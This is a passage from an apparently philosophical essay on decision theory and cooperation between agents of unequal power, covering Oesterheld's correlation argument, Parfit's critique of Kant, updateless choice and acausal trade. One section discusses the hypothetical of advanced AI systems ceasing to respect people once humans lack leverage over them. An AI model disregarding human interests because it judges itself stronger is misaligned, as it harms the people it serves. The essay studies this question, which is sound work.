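One possible criterion is whether an agent can directly return the help it receives. Luca, another of Oesterheld's characters, believes that computation alone cannot produce consciousness. He cares mainly about conscious experience, so he is indifferent to what happens in universes that run entirely on computable laws. The inhabitants of those universes can still reason about cooperation, and they may care about what happens in his. Luca has worked out some of what they want and could easily provide it, but they can do nothing for him. If he excludes them for this reason, agents he cannot help in return have the same reason to exclude him. Oesterheld concludes that Luca should help the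 inhabitants, assuming that some of the agents he cannot help in return could advance his goals.

Excluding beings that cannot choose passes the test if the agent excludes them because they make no choices that could correlate with its own. Every other agent that follows this reasoning adopts the same rule, and the rule protects all of them because they can all choose. The exclusion would fail if the agent's real reason were that such beings cannot fight back, since stronger agents could exclude the agent for the same reason.

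### The problem of description

The second step of the test assumes that we know which parts of an agent's reasoning carry over to other agents. Suppose a civilisation wants to mine an inhabited moon. It adopts a rule to ignore the interests of six-limbed beings who live on the third moon of a ringed planet and whom an expedition discovers in its fortieth year. Probably no other agent will ever be in a position to apply this rule, so adopting it seems to have no downside for the civilisation. Any agent could write an equally specific rule for any exclusion, because no two situations are alike in every detail.

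Kant's ethics faces a similar difficulty. His Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on a maxim (roughly, a policy or aim) unless one could rationally will that everyone act on it. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Derek Parfit (2002) argues that an agent applying the formula cannot appeal to the wrongness of the act, because the formula is supposed to explain what makes acts wrong. The agent also cannot assume that reason requires concern for others. It must therefore base its judgment of what it could will on other grounds, such as its own interests, which makes the formula closely resemble the argument from correlation.

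According to Parfit, the formula works best when many people could act on the maxim, when each act has roughly the same effects however many people do likewise, and when those effects fall on people at random or roughly equally. The donation ladder meets all three conditions if nobody knows her place on it. The rule about the six-limbed beings fails the first condition, because hardly anyone else could act on it.

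*Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010), a blog post, quotes an example of an arbitrarily specific maxim from Parfit's *On What Matters*. A thief steals a wallet from a woman in white who is eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. His maxim is to steal whenever he can in exactly these circumstances. He could happily will that everyone do the same, since almost nobody will ever get the chance, so Kant's formula seems to permit the theft. Critics call this the rarity objection. Parfit proposes dropping the thief's maxim and describing the act by its morally relevant features. The strawberries are irrelevant, but it may be relevant that the thief is robbing someone no richer than himself for his own amusement.

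The blog post objects that this solution assumes what the formula was supposed to provide. If we must already know which features are morally relevant, then the formula depends on some more fundamental principle. A reader answers that a Kantian could treat some judgements of relevance as basic, just as he may treat it as basic that nobody is entitled to make an exception of himself.

An agent that reasons from correlation needs to know which features affect its decision and which of those also affect the decisions of similar agents, but not which features are morally relevant. In Parfit's example, a thief robs a woman who is eating strawberries. If he would also have robbed her had she been eating cherries, the strawberries didn't affect his decision. Parfit stipulates that they did, because the thief is a whimsical kleptomaniac. But then the thief resembles everyone who would rob whoever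 suits a whim, and some of those people may have whims that single him out as a victim.

Oesterheld sees a similar difference between his problem and Kant's. There may be no single correct way to state the maxim behind an action, but he thinks it makes sense to speak of a correct answer about how decisions correlate, even if that answer depends on the agent's prior probabilities. This removes the circularity in Parfit's solution, but an agent still has to estimate how widely others share its reasons.

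### Names, positions and R. M. Hare

A maxim that many people can act on may still favour a particular group. Parfit imagines a white racist in the age of segregation who excludes Black guests from his hotel. The racist can will that every hotel owner do the same, because they would never turn him away. This case fails Parfit's third condition, since the burdens all fall on one group. Parfit considers restating such maxims from the agent's point of view. On this restatement, a man who treats women as inferior is treating the *opposite* sex as inferior, so if he willed that everyone do the same, he would be willing that women treat men as inferior.

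This is the same change as going from "respect humans" to "respect my own kind". Parfit doubts that it is enough to rescue Kant's formula. Men have had more power than women, so they may have little to fear from the restated maxim. The rich could happily will that the poor give them nothing, because the poor have nothing to give. An agent loses something from a mirrored exclusion only if whoever excludes it could otherwise have helped it or spared it harm.

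The philosopher R. M. Hare offered another way to deal with both the thief and the hotel owner. He held that moral judgements are universal prescriptions. These can be as specific as one likes, but they cannot contain proper names, and whoever makes one must accept it for every position in the situation it describes. The ban on names rules out little by itself, because someone who wants to favour humans can replace the word "human" with a description of human anatomy. The requirement to accept the prescription from every position is much stronger. The thief would have to accept being robbed if he were the woman with the strawberries, and the hotel owner would have to accept being turned away if he were Black, even though neither will ever be in that position.

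Parfit classifies Hare's view as a version of Kant's formula in which we suppose that we will be in everyone's position. He reports John Rawls's objection that if we imagine living all these lives ourselves, we may treat one person's gain as compensation for another's burden, as though a single person had both.

A correlational agent has a more basic reason not to rely on Hare's requirement. It respects others because it can expect to gain by doing so, and it expects to lose nothing in a position that neither it nor anyone it cares about could occupy. This also separates it from Kant. Parfit gives the example of someone who has no children so that she has more time to work for the future of humanity. If everyone acted on this maxim, humanity would have no future, so Kant's formula seems to condemn it. An agent that reasons from correlation would ask how many more people are likely to remain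 childless if she does. If the answer is a few thousand, human extinction is not a relevant consequence of her choice.

### Searching for a convenient description

Such an agent can still object to the mining civilisation's rule, because the civilisation wanted the moon first and then looked for a description that would let it ignore the inhabitants. It had no prior interest in limbs or ringed planets. Other civilisations won't arrive at the same description, but they may search in the same way, and some of the rules they find will exclude the mining civilisation. Their decisions to look for such a rule can be strongly correlated even though the rules have nothing in common.

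In terms of the ladder, let *s* be how much more likely other agents are to search for a convenient description if this agent does. Suppose each search lets the searcher refuse a fraction *f* of the successors it might meet, and each agent is equally likely to fall under someone else's description. The agent saves 2*f* by searching and should expect to lose 5*sf*. A narrower description reduces the saving and the expected loss in the same proportion, so searching is a mistake whenever *s* exceeds 0.4, whether the description excludes half of all successors or one in a thousand.

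A rule can be specific without being arbitrary. "Help unless you would lose more than 3" is more specific than "help", but an agent could adopt it without knowing whether it would be the one who avoids the loss or the one who goes without help. A rough check is whether the agent would have chosen the description before it knew who would fall under it, as the players did with the numbers on their invitations.

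The objection assumes that others are likely to mirror an agent's policy rather than its individual acts. Kantians disagree about whether policies matter in this way. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, argues that Kant's formula should not refer to policies, because many policies lead to right acts on some occasions and wrong acts on others. An egoist who does whatever is best for himself may pay his debts to protect his reputation, and paying debts is not wrong. Hoesch and Sticker (2021), in *Parfit’s Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*, defend policies as objects of moral judgement, because they show what a person would do in other circumstances. An egoist who harmlessly takes medicine for a cold would have taken it even if a dying person had needed it.

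Whatever the answer in ethics, a correlational agent has to consider its policy, because how it decides is evidence of how similar agents decide. Suppose a second civilisation leaves its own moon-dwellers in peace only because their moon contains nothing worth mining. It may have the same policy as the first civilisation, in which case its restraint gives it little reason to expect others to respect its interests when it has something they want.

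As with the land-dwellers who ignore sea-dwellers, it is hard to decide how abstractly to describe the mining civilisation's policy. A very specific description is "ignore six-limbed beings on a certain moon", which hardly any other agent could share as a policy. A very abstract one is "do whatever best serves your goals", which also fits agents who respect everybody and so does not determine whom to exclude. The objection requires a description between these two but includes no rule for finding one.

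In practice, an agent has to consider several descriptions of what it is doing and estimate how likely it is that others' choices follow each one. If it thinks they mostly follow the narrowest, it will expect to lose little by excluding others. A critic can reply that the agent reached this estimate because it was convenient, and that others will do the same. But this accusation is another, more abstract description of what the agent is doing, and the agent can again ask how many others it fits. Some agents reached their estimates honestly, so it doesn't fit them.

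It also does not apply to an agent that already knows of an important difference between itself and others, and so does not need to search for one. The mining civilisation had to invent a reason that would apply to nobody else, but a civilisation that knows it is stronger than everyone it could ever meet already has such a reason, and that reason bears directly on what it stands to lose.

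## What changes when an agent knows it is the stronger party

The case for a broad criterion has so far relied on agents not knowing their rank. A player on the donation ladder helps her successor because she probably has a predecessor, and a civilisation spares its primitive neighbour because a stronger one may find it. Neither reason applies to an agent that knows it is at the top. Suppose a civilisation knows that no one will ever be able to help it, harm it or obstruct its goals. If it leaves a weaker neighbour's resources alone, other civilisations in its position may be more likely to do the same, but none of them can do anything for it, so it loses *c* and gets nothing back.

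The rule "ignore the weak if you know you are the strongest" is still arbitrary, since it leaves out reciprocators. But if a civilisation knows it is the strongest, there is no stronger party that could use the same reasoning to ignore its interests.

### The ladder with known positions

Oesterheld considers a version of the donation ladder in which every player knows her number. As before, each can give the next player $5 or keep $2, and all of them reason similarly. A player in the middle of the list is in almost the same situation as her predecessor, so she might expect him to choose as she does.

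No. 1 has no predecessor, so helping would cost her $2 and bring her nothing, and she keeps the money. No. 2 can work this out, and her own choice gives her no further evidence about No. 1's, so she expects no help and keeps her $2 as well. No. 3 foresees No. 2's choice and also keeps her money, and the same reasoning applies to each later player in turn. With 100 players, everyone ends up with $2. If they had all helped, No. 1 would have had nothing and the other 99 would have had $5 each.

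Standard game theory reaches a similar result when two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds. Neither has any reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Oesterheld notes that many people find the conclusion unsatisfactory even in this standard case.

No. 42 refuses to help only because he has thought about what the 41 players above him will do, and Oesterheld suggests that he might do better not to think about it. No. 1 will almost certainly notice that she gains by refusing, and perhaps No. 2 will too. But a player with a two-digit number might reason only that his predecessor's situation is much like his own, so they will probably choose alike. If he stops reasoning there, players with similar numbers probably will too, and nearly all of them gain.

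This is a fragile way to save cooperation, because a player who has already followed the chain of reasoning cannot easily forget it. Also, if the players near the top refuse and those further down help, the highest player who helps gets nothing from those above her. If she can tell that she is that player, she has the same reason to refuse that No. 1 has.

### Keeping a policy chosen in ignorance

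An updateless agent avoids the collapse by following the policy it would have chosen before it learned its number. Oesterheld explains the idea with a problem called *counterfactual mugging*. A highly reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains you nothing, since the $10,000 was only available after heads. But before the toss, a commitment to pay was worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, so an updateless agent pays.

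Such an agent still responds to what it learns. If it bites into an apple that tastes foul, it throws the apple away, because it would have planned to do that with a foul apple. Its behaviour is unusual only in the rare cases where the best plan made in advance differs from the best act given what it has since learned.

Suppose each of the 100 players on the ladder was equally likely to receive any number, and their choices always match. The average payoff is $4.95 if all help and $2 if none do. A player who chose before seeing her number would help, and an updateless No. 1 keeps to this policy even though it costs her $2.

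If No. 1 were exempt and everyone else helped, she would keep $2 but No. 2 would lose $5, so the average would fall by 3 cents. Exempting No. 2 as well would lower it by another 3 cents, and so on down the list. If the link strength *q* is 0.6 rather than 1, a player who has not seen her number saves an average of 2 cents by exempting No. 1 but should expect to lose 3 cents, because she is just as likely to be No. 2. The exemption is worthwhile only if *c* exceeds *qb*, in which case helping was not worthwhile at any position.

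No. 1 may ask why she should follow a policy that suited her before she knew who she was. Oesterheld answers that an agent gains by committing to pay before it knows how the coin will land. Making a separate commitment for every such problem would be tedious, so the agent does better to commit once to treating all future information this way. The commitment is still worthwhile after the coin has landed, as long as the agent has not learned the result.

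This argument gives no such reason to an agent that already knows the result. Oesterheld says that someone who had always reasoned correctly about decision theory would have become updateless before the news arrived, but No. 1 can reply that she did not. Oesterheld also mentions arguments for updateless choice that don't depend on an earlier opportunity to commit, including one of Drescher's, but calls them more complicated and not well established.

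A player who turns over a numbered card can go back to what she believed before she saw the number. An agent that has always known it is the stronger party has no such earlier beliefs to return to, so it would have to set aside some of what it knows and imagine that it might have been the weaker one. Anyone who thinks it should do this has to explain why, and which beliefs it should set aside.

### The chance that nobody stands above

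On the ladder, players learn their numbers for certain. Elsewhere, an agent has to judge its rank from evidence, and may be wrong. Let *t* be the chance that nobody stands above it. The expected return from helping shrinks by a factor of 1 − *t*, so helping is the better choice when

(1 − *t*)*qb* > *c*.

If *q* is 0.6, *b* is 5 and *c* is 2, the left side is 3(1 − *t*), so helping is worthwhile only when *t* is below one third. An agent with these payoffs has reason to ignore the weak even if it thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that it is at the top.

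The limit varies greatly with the cost. The table gives the value of *t* below which helping is worthwhile when the benefit is fixed at 5.

| Cost of helping | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never pays | 33% | 56% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 97% | 98% |

An agent that is 90 per cent sure it is the stronger party therefore still has reason to respect others' interests when it gives up very little by doing so compared with what it would gain from similar respect. This applies to the civilisation that valued its own survival at 100 units and its neighbour's resources at 5, which has reason to respect its neighbour up to a confidence of eleven twelfths, or about 92 per cent.

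A smaller concession does not always raise the limit, because it may also shrink the benefit. Suppose the same civilisation leaves its neighbour only a tenth of what it could take. It then gives up 0.5 instead of 5. But its choice is evidence only that stronger civilisations will make a similarly small concession. If they follow the same rule, they will leave it only a tenth of what it has, so the benefit falls from 100 to 10 and the limit is still eleven twelfths.

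### How an agent could know that it is the strongest

A civilisation that searches the sky and finds nobody stronger has some evidence that it is the strongest, and this evidence is better the more visible a stronger civilisation would be. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts out thinking it has a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest. If a stronger civilisation would have an 80 per cent chance of escaping notice, an empty search raises that figure to about 56 per cent. If a stronger civilisation would have only a 20 per cent chance of escaping notice, the figure rises to about 83 per cent. Both results are below the threshold of eleven twelfths (about 92 per cent), so the civilisation should still spare its neighbour.

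Someone who thinks intelligent life is extremely rare would start with a much higher estimate. A stronger civilisation might also exist but be too far away ever to arrive. But a civilisation with billions of years ahead of it has to consider which others might turn up in that time, including ones that are weaker today.

Oesterheld gives a correlational reason for civilisations to hide their power. If one civilisation hides its power, others are more likely to do the same, and then none of them knows who would win a confrontation. If they all advertised their strength, the strongest would learn that it had nothing to fear and would have no reason to be friendly, unless it had already committed to being friendly or was updateless.

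An agent that can see everything in its universe might still be subject to a stronger one. Oesterheld mentions simulations, whose makers can do what they like to the inhabitants, while the inhabitants can do little or nothing to the makers. The makers might reward kindness, but they might instead reward efficiency or ruthlessness, or take no interest in the inhabitants' conduct. On correlational grounds, the possibility of being in a simulation matters only if the makers' decisions about the inhabitants are correlated with the inhabitants' decisions about agents weaker than themselves.

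An agent that no one can harm may still benefit from others' help. A civilisation that controls everything it can reach might, for example, want there to be less suffering everywhere, and distant agents could act on that goal where it cannot. Such a civilisation is strong only locally, and the relevant *t* is the chance that no one anywhere could advance its goals. Oesterheld also doubts that an agent could learn enough about a whole multiverse to be sure of its standing there, because an agent that loses by cooperating in one universe may gain in others.

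This reply does not work for every powerful agent. Oesterheld lists conditions an agent must meet to gain from cooperating across a multiverse. Two of these conditions are that the agent cares about states of the world, not only its own experiences or actions, and that it cares about what happens in regions where other cooperators live. A ruler who cares only about its own territory, and knows that nobody can enter it, does not meet the second condition.

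Local rulers with goals beyond their own regions might decide to respect only other local rulers. Each would know that the rule included it, so they would keep one another's help. But they could lose the help of weak civilisations elsewhere. The rulers exclude the weak because the weak have no power over them. A distant ruler has no power over weak civilisations in a region it cannot reach, so if those civilisations reason in the same way, they will ignore its goals. If there are many more weak civilisations than rulers, their help could be worth more than what the rulers gain by excluding them, provided that decisions at such different levels of power are linked strongly enough.

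A rule that respects only agents above a certain level of power is even worse for agents who do not know that they rule anything, because more powerful agents will be tempted to set the threshold just below their own level, excluding the weaker ones.

### When those above are sure of their rank

The formula (1 − *t*)*qb* > *c* treats *q* as fixed, but *q* may fall near the top. An agent can be quite sure that someone stronger exists and still doubt that the stronger agent will respect it, because the stronger agent may be confident of its own supremacy. Let *u* be the chance that whoever stands above me is confident enough to ignore those below, whatever I do. My choice is then linked only to the choices of those who are not so confident, and helping pays when

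(1 − *t*)(1 − *u*)*qb* > *c*.

Suppose *qb* is still 3, *c* is still 2, and *t* is 0.1. If *u* is 0.2, the left side is 2.16 and I should help. If *u* is 0.3, it is 1.89 and I should not. I then ignore those below me even though I am 90 per cent sure that I am not the strongest. The agents below me may anticipate this, which raises their own *u* and leads some of them to stop helping too. The collapse that happens on the ladder with known positions can therefore begin even if nobody is certain of her number.

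How far dropping out spreads depends on how much the agents' evidence about their rank differs. If an agent has much the same evidence as the agents above it, they are about as unsure of their rank as it is of its own, so *u* is low. If each agent can tell from its evidence roughly where it ranks, the agents near the top drop out first, followed by those who can see that they are just below. Hiding one's power prevents this only if it also leaves the strongest agents unsure of their rank.

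Another reason for *q* to fall near the top is that ruthlessness may help agents get there. A civilisation that takes whatever it can may grow faster than one that spares its neighbours. If so, more of the civilisations strong enough to threaten others will ignore the weak, and argument may do little to change them. If only one in three is a reciprocator with a link of 0.6, and the others have no link, the average link is 0.2. Sparing the weak is then worthwhile only if the benefit is more than five times the loss, even for a civilisation that is certain to meet someone stronger. But civilisations that cooperate may instead outgrow those that fight alone, because they can share knowledge and defend one another. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question that decision theory does not settle.

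### Repeated dealings and negotiating power

An agent may also have a causal reason to help weaker agents. Suppose stronger agents check whether it has helped those weaker than itself, and help it only if it has. Let *p* be how much a good record raises the chance that a stronger agent will help. The agent then gains by helping when (1 − *t*)*pb* > *c*, which is the earlier condition with *p* in place of *q*. If everyone follows this practice and expects to be judged in turn, nobody gains by abandoning it.

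The practice does not require agents to think alike, but they must be able to find out what others have done, so it can fail if agents hide their actions or forge the record. Universal neglect can also sustain itself, because if no stronger agent rewards kindness to the weak, no agent gains by being the first to show it. An agent that knows it is the strongest has no stronger agent to reward its kindness, so the causal argument fails in the same case as the correlational one.

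Yudkowsky sets narrower limits on reciprocity. The blog post *chatgpt self portrait* quotes his view that reciprocity in humans is an "executing adaptation", an evolved trait that operates whether or not it serves people's aims. He writes that reciprocity is "not strategically convergent for all minds toward all other minds", meaning that not every kind of mind will come to reciprocate with every other just by pursuing its own goals. He thinks reciprocity serves an agent's goals only if the agent follows a logical decision theory and the other party is good at predicting such agents and has negotiating power. A logical decision theory is roughly one on which an agent's choice also settles what any accurate model of its reasoning will choose.

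A reader of the post asks whether Yudkowsky means only single encounters, since reciprocity also seems to benefit other kinds of agent when they interact repeatedly. Repetition does make his first two conditions unnecessary. An agent that considers only the effects of its acts can do well by cooperating with a machine that plays tit for tat, even though the machine predicts nothing. But this works only because the machine's next move can help or hurt the agent, which is a kind of negotiating power. An agent gains nothing from repeated encounters with weaker parties that can never help or harm it.

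A successor on the donation ladder has no negotiating power. If Yudkowsky's conditions apply only to returning favours directly, they do not affect the ladder argument, because a player on the ladder hopes for help from her predecessor. If they apply to any strategic reason for benefiting someone, they contradict the argument. Yudkowsky does not specify which he means in the short statement quoted in the post.

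*chatgpt self portrait* applies the point to relations between people and AI systems. It recommends reciprocity towards today's language models as an effective way to get good results from them, but expects this to stop working once AI systems are so advanced that people lack the leverage to make reciprocity worthwhile for the systems. Reciprocity might still survive if the systems had non-strategic reasons for it, or if their treatment of people were correlated with how they treat one another. The paper calls this a slim hope, because the systems would have to keep using methods that are not the best for their goals indefinitely.

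Oesterheld's reasoning gives some grounds to question that last step. If an AI system thought it might meet a stronger one that reasons in similar ways, respecting weaker parties could be its best policy and not a leftover habit. This holds only if the system thinks such a meeting is likely enough and its decision about people is linked to the stronger system's decision about it. A capable system might distinguish carefully between people and other AI systems. Whether it loses by doing so depends on whether its reason for the distinction would also lead a stronger system to exclude it.

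### An agent that has made no commitment

An agent can still gain by becoming updateless if it does not yet know its rank. Suppose a civilisation is about to complete a survey that will reveal every civilisation's strength to all of them, and it now thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is the strongest. With *qb* at 3 and *c* at 2, committing before the survey to help those below is worth 0.8 × 3 − 2 = 0.4. If the civilisation makes no commitment, and the others reason likewise, they will all learn their ranks from the survey and none will help. The civilisation could also cancel the survey, but it might need the results for other purposes, and an early commitment lets it use them without losing cooperation. Oesterheld similarly concludes that it is important to persuade cooperators to become updateless before they receive any information that would greatly alter the terms of cooperation.

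A civilisation's commitment has to change how it will actually decide, not just what it says, because the strongest civilisation will want to abandon its commitment once it sees the results. If a civilisation expects to break its commitment on learning that it is the strongest, it should expect similar civilisations to do the same.

An agent that already knows it is the strongest, and made no commitment beforehand, has less reason to respect others. Oesterheld accepts that No. 1 "wins" by refusing once she knows her position, unless she is already updateless. She may still have reason to commit herself about things she has yet to learn. She may not stay the strongest, and despite her military strength she may need knowledge or help that others have. If she has no such uncertainty and cares about nothing beyond her reach, correlation gives her no reason to respect anyone. Any reason to spare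 the weak must then come from her own goals, such as caring what happens to the weak.

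## Why equal respect for everything that exists would defeat the agent's goals

Most agents do not know that they are the strongest, so they still have reason to avoid arbitrary exclusions. If excluding the weak, the distant or the unfamiliar makes an agent's own exclusion more likely, perhaps the safest course is to exclude nothing. An *all-inclusive criterion* gives equal respect to everything that exists, whether or not it can choose or reciprocate, so stones, rivers and stars count as much as civilisations.

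Respecting everything equally has some appeal, because an agent cannot be sure which of the possible reasons for its exclusions other agents share. Someone who ignores stones may be doing so because they make no choices, and no agent who reciprocates has to fear being excluded for that reason. But she may be ignoring them because they are nothing like her, and a stranger acting on the same reason could exclude her. If she excludes nothing, she doesn't have to work out which reason she is acting on.

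According to readers of Drescher, he favours counting the interests of a wide range of beings but leaves out those that make no choices, because nothing in their position mirrors the agent's.

### What it costs to respect things

An agent that respects a stone gets nothing back, either from the stone or from anyone else. The stone makes no choices, so the agent's choice cannot be evidence that the stone will reciprocate. Other agents may become more likely to respect stones too, but this does not benefit the first agent, because it is not a stone.

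Suppose an agent's choices affect *R* reciprocators and *M* other things, and that respecting each of them costs *c*. Each reciprocator can give the agent a benefit *b*, with link strength *q*. Compared with respecting nobody, the broad criterion is worth *R*(*qb* − *c*) and the all-inclusive criterion is worth

*R*(*qb* − *c*) − *Mc*.

For illustration, let *R* be 10, *q* 0.6, *b* 5 and *c* 2. The all-inclusive criterion is then worth 10 − 2*M*.

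| Other things (*M*) | Broad criterion | All-inclusive criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | −30 |

Each additional thing an agent respects reduces its gain from cooperation. An agent that respects everything still does better than one that respects nobody when there are fewer than five other things, but with more than five it would do better not to cooperate at all.

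Whether the all-inclusive criterion benefits the agent depends on the ratio of things to reciprocators. It breaks even when *M*/*R* equals *qb*/*c* − 1, which in this example is one thing for every two reciprocators. If *q* were 0.9 and *b* were 20, the break-even ratio would be eight things per reciprocator, but any beach has more grains of sand than that for each person on it.

An agent could limit its losses by fixing a budget. Suppose it sets aside 20 units, the amount it would spend on ten reciprocators under the broad criterion, and divides them equally among those ten and 90 other things. Each recipient gets 0.2 instead of 2. If benefits shrink in proportion, each reciprocator gains 0.5 instead of 5. The agent can expect the same treatment from others, which is worth 0.6 × 10 × 0.5 = 3. It spends 20 to get 3 because agents who follow this policy spend most of their budgets on things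 that cannot give anything back. The budget caps the loss at 20, but the break-even point is still five other things.

The fear of exclusion can make up for the cost of counting things only if there are few enough of them. If excluding them raises each reciprocator's probability of excluding the agent by *e*, the agent saves *Mc* and should expect to lose *Reb*. In the example, it saves 2*M* and should expect to lose 50*e*. With four things, counting them is better than excluding them only if *e* is above 0.16. With 25 things, *e* would have to be above 1, which is impossible.

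If the agent excludes things because they make no choices, *e* should be close to zero, since every reciprocator makes choices. Another agent may still fail to recognise this one as a chooser. That risk is a reason to look carefully at doubtful cases before excluding them, but hardly a reason to spare things that clearly make no choices, such as grains of sand.

A defender of the all-inclusive criterion might reply that respecting a stone sets the agent back much less than respecting a civilisation, since often the agent only has to walk round it. If respecting each thing sets the agent back by a smaller amount *d*, it can respect *R*(*qb* − *c*)/*d* things before it loses the whole gain from cooperation. In the example this is a thousand things if *d* is 0.01, and a million if *d* is 0.00001. A litre of coarse sand contains about a million grains. Respecting some things takes no sacrifice,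 such as a star the agent could never reach, but the agent would have left that star alone anyway.

The defender could also give each thing a very small weight. This abandons equal respect, and it reduces the loss but produces no return. An agent that respects others only because their choices correlate with its own does best to give no weight to things that it is certain make no choices.

### Things without interests

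The formula assumes that respecting a stone requires the agent to give something up, but it is hard to say what respecting a stone would involve. Respecting an interest means counting a loss against any option that causes it, so the stone must have something to lose. When a sculptor carves a block of marble into a horse, it is unclear whether the block has lost its shape or gained one.

Oesterheld points out that agents can benefit one another only if they know, or can eventually find out, what the others want. This is already difficult with distant civilisations, though he thinks evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution can provide at least weak evidence about their values. It is impossible with the marble, because the marble doesn't want anything.

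If stones have no interests, respecting their interests changes nothing, so the all-inclusive criterion recommends the same actions as the broad criterion. The two differ only if the agent attributes some interest to the stone, and then the agent has to choose which one.

Suppose the agent attributes to the stone an interest in staying whole. It has no better evidence for this than for an interest in being broken up. If it gives the two equal weight, breaking the stone satisfies one interest and frustrates the other, and so does leaving it alone, so the total is zero either way. The same holds for more complicated interests. For any function *u* that assigns a value to each outcome, there is an opposite function −*u*, and the two add up to zero whatever happens. An agent with no reason to favour *u* over −*u* should therefore choose as if the stone had no interests.

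The agent could break the tie by stipulating that everything has an interest in continuing to exist. This at least gives the all-inclusive criterion definite content, and is probably how most people imagine respecting everything.

### Acts that use things up

Equal respect for everything that exists would defeat the agent's goals because almost everything an agent does uses or destroys something. Farmers break up soil, builders quarry stone, and anyone who lights a fire burns the wood. If equal respect ruled out destroying anything, the agent could not do any of these things, or even eat.

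Weighing the losses instead of forbidding them helps very little. Suppose an agent wants to build a shelter worth 100 to itself and 20 to each of ten reciprocators, for a total of 300, but has to break 2,000 stones to build it. If each broken stone counts as a loss of 1, building the shelter is 1,700 worse than not building it. The agent could go ahead only if it counted each stone's loss at less than 0.15. If it chose a figure that low in order to get its shelter, the figure would reflect what the agent wants, not what the stones lose.

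Equal weights also leave the agent's own goals with very little influence. If it counts itself, *R* reciprocators and *M* other things equally, its own goals get 1/(1 + *R* + *M*) of the total weight in its decisions. With ten reciprocators and a million other things, that is less than a millionth. This defeats the agent's purpose, because it began to respect others in the expectation that doing so would advance its own goals.

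Doing nothing does not solve the problem. Cliffs erode and stars burn up their hydrogen even if no one intervenes. If the agent has to count every loss it could prevent, it must spend its time protecting cliffs from erosion. If it has to count only the losses it causes, it can let the cliffs erode but still cannot quarry them, however much it or anyone else needs the stone.

It is also unclear how many things there are. A boulder might be one thing or a billion grains. If an agent counts it as one thing, crushing it into gravel destroys one thing and creates thousands. That would be a small wrong, or a large benefit if new things make up for old ones. Two agents who divide the world up differently could both resolve to respect everything and then act in opposite ways. One agent's resolution would then be poor evidence of how others will act, which weakens the correlation that was supposed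 to make the resolution worthwhile. Reciprocators are easier to count because each is a separate decision-maker.

An agent that thinks a mountain is worth preserving for its own sake already has the mountain's survival among its goals, and needs no argument from reciprocity. If the agent doesn't care about the mountain but another reciprocator does, the broad criterion gives it some protection, depending on how much that reciprocator cares. Suppose the agent would gain 2 by quarrying the mountain, the other reciprocator would lose 5, and the agent could expect restraint of the same value in return. With *q* at 0.6, that restraint is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the agent, so it should leave the mountain alone. If the other reciprocator would lose only 3, the restraint is worth 1.8 and the agent should quarry the mountain.

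### Beings that might have existed

The worry about arbitrary exclusion can extend even to merely possible beings. An agent that ignores them benefits from existing when they do not, much as a strong civilisation benefits from its strength. If things had gone differently, another agent with quite different goals might have existed in its place.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the world will contain an agent that wants more art or one that wants more silence. Whichever agent exists can give up 2 units of its own goal to advance the other's goal by 5. If both kinds of agent would do this, the expected gain for each goal before the toss is half of 5 minus half of 2, or 1.5. But once the agent that wants art exists, it loses 2 units of art by advancing silence and gains nothing in return.

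Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot affect each other, in which each does its part because it expects the others to do likewise. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) considers the proposal that every agent should abide by an ideal agreement among all possible agents, weighted by their prior probabilities, and disregard the fact that it is one of those that exist. He argues that an agent has no reason to do this. The proposal resembles updateless choice, but he thinks the case for it is much weaker.

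Armstrong's argument depends on when a commitment is profitable. In counterfactual mugging, an agent gains by resolving before the toss to pay the predictor $100 if the coin lands tails. In his view, an agent that first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails has been lucky and has no reason to undo its luck.

He illustrates this with a version in which the fact that 17 × 19 = 323 replaces the coin landing tails. Someone who hears this may briefly be unsure whether it is true and could resolve then to pay regardless, but she would do better to check the multiplication.

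An agent can usually commit itself before such problems arise, but it cannot do so before it exists, and once it exists, it has already won the toss. As Armstrong puts it, "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late," just as a driver who is safely home has no reason to insure the trip.

A defender of updateless choice can object that profit after the fact is the wrong standard, since an updateless player at the top of the donation ladder also pays $2 and gets nothing. Armstrong replies that an agent that refuses the deal with possible beings would never want to change its mind, whereas a causal decision theorist who foresees Newcomb's problem would want to become the sort of agent that gets the million. On this reply, existing agents have no reason to start serving possible beings, but the reply does not show that an agent already built to ignore its own existence is making a mistake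 by its own standards. Armstrong adds that even if some ideal agent ought to accept the deal, humans are not ideal agents, and neither they nor the agents they create have to accept it.

He allows for a few exceptions. If someone had simulated both possible agents before either existed, the simulated agents could have benefited from a deal, and an agent that suspects it is such a simulation may have reason to agree. A large network of existing agents might also enforce the agreement, so that complying serves an agent's goals. But the agent would then be complying because of what existing agents will do, and possible beings would benefit only indirectly.

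The last exception is *modal realism*, the view that all possible worlds exist. If this is true, the lover of silence exists in some other world. The lover of art can cooperate with her in the same way as with someone in a distant part of this world, as long as she cares about what happens there. Possible beings who can choose would then be reciprocators, but stones in other worlds, like stones in this one, would not be.

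Even then, an agent would have trouble acting on their interests. *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, an online essay, objects that each party knows only what it can deduce about the other from its own model of the wider universe, and that there are far more possible entities to consider than atoms in the visible universe. Oesterheld faces this difficulty too, but he can appeal to what is known about how evolution shapes values. An agent can learn little from that evidence about beings who are merely conceivable, since many of them did not evolve. For each possible being that wants more art there is another that wants less, and unless the agent has some reason to think one is more probable, their interests cancel out like those of the stone.

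Respecting a being that might exist differs from respecting one that doesn't, because it guards against the possibility that the agent has failed to notice someone. Suppose an agent assigns probability *h* to the existence of an unseen reciprocator that could provide the benefit *b*, and that respecting its interests means giving up *c* whether it exists or not. The expected return is *hqb*, and with the earlier numbers respect is worthwhile when *h* is above two thirds. If *c* is 0.3 instead of 2, a probability above one tenth is enough.

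### A moral case for a very wide circle

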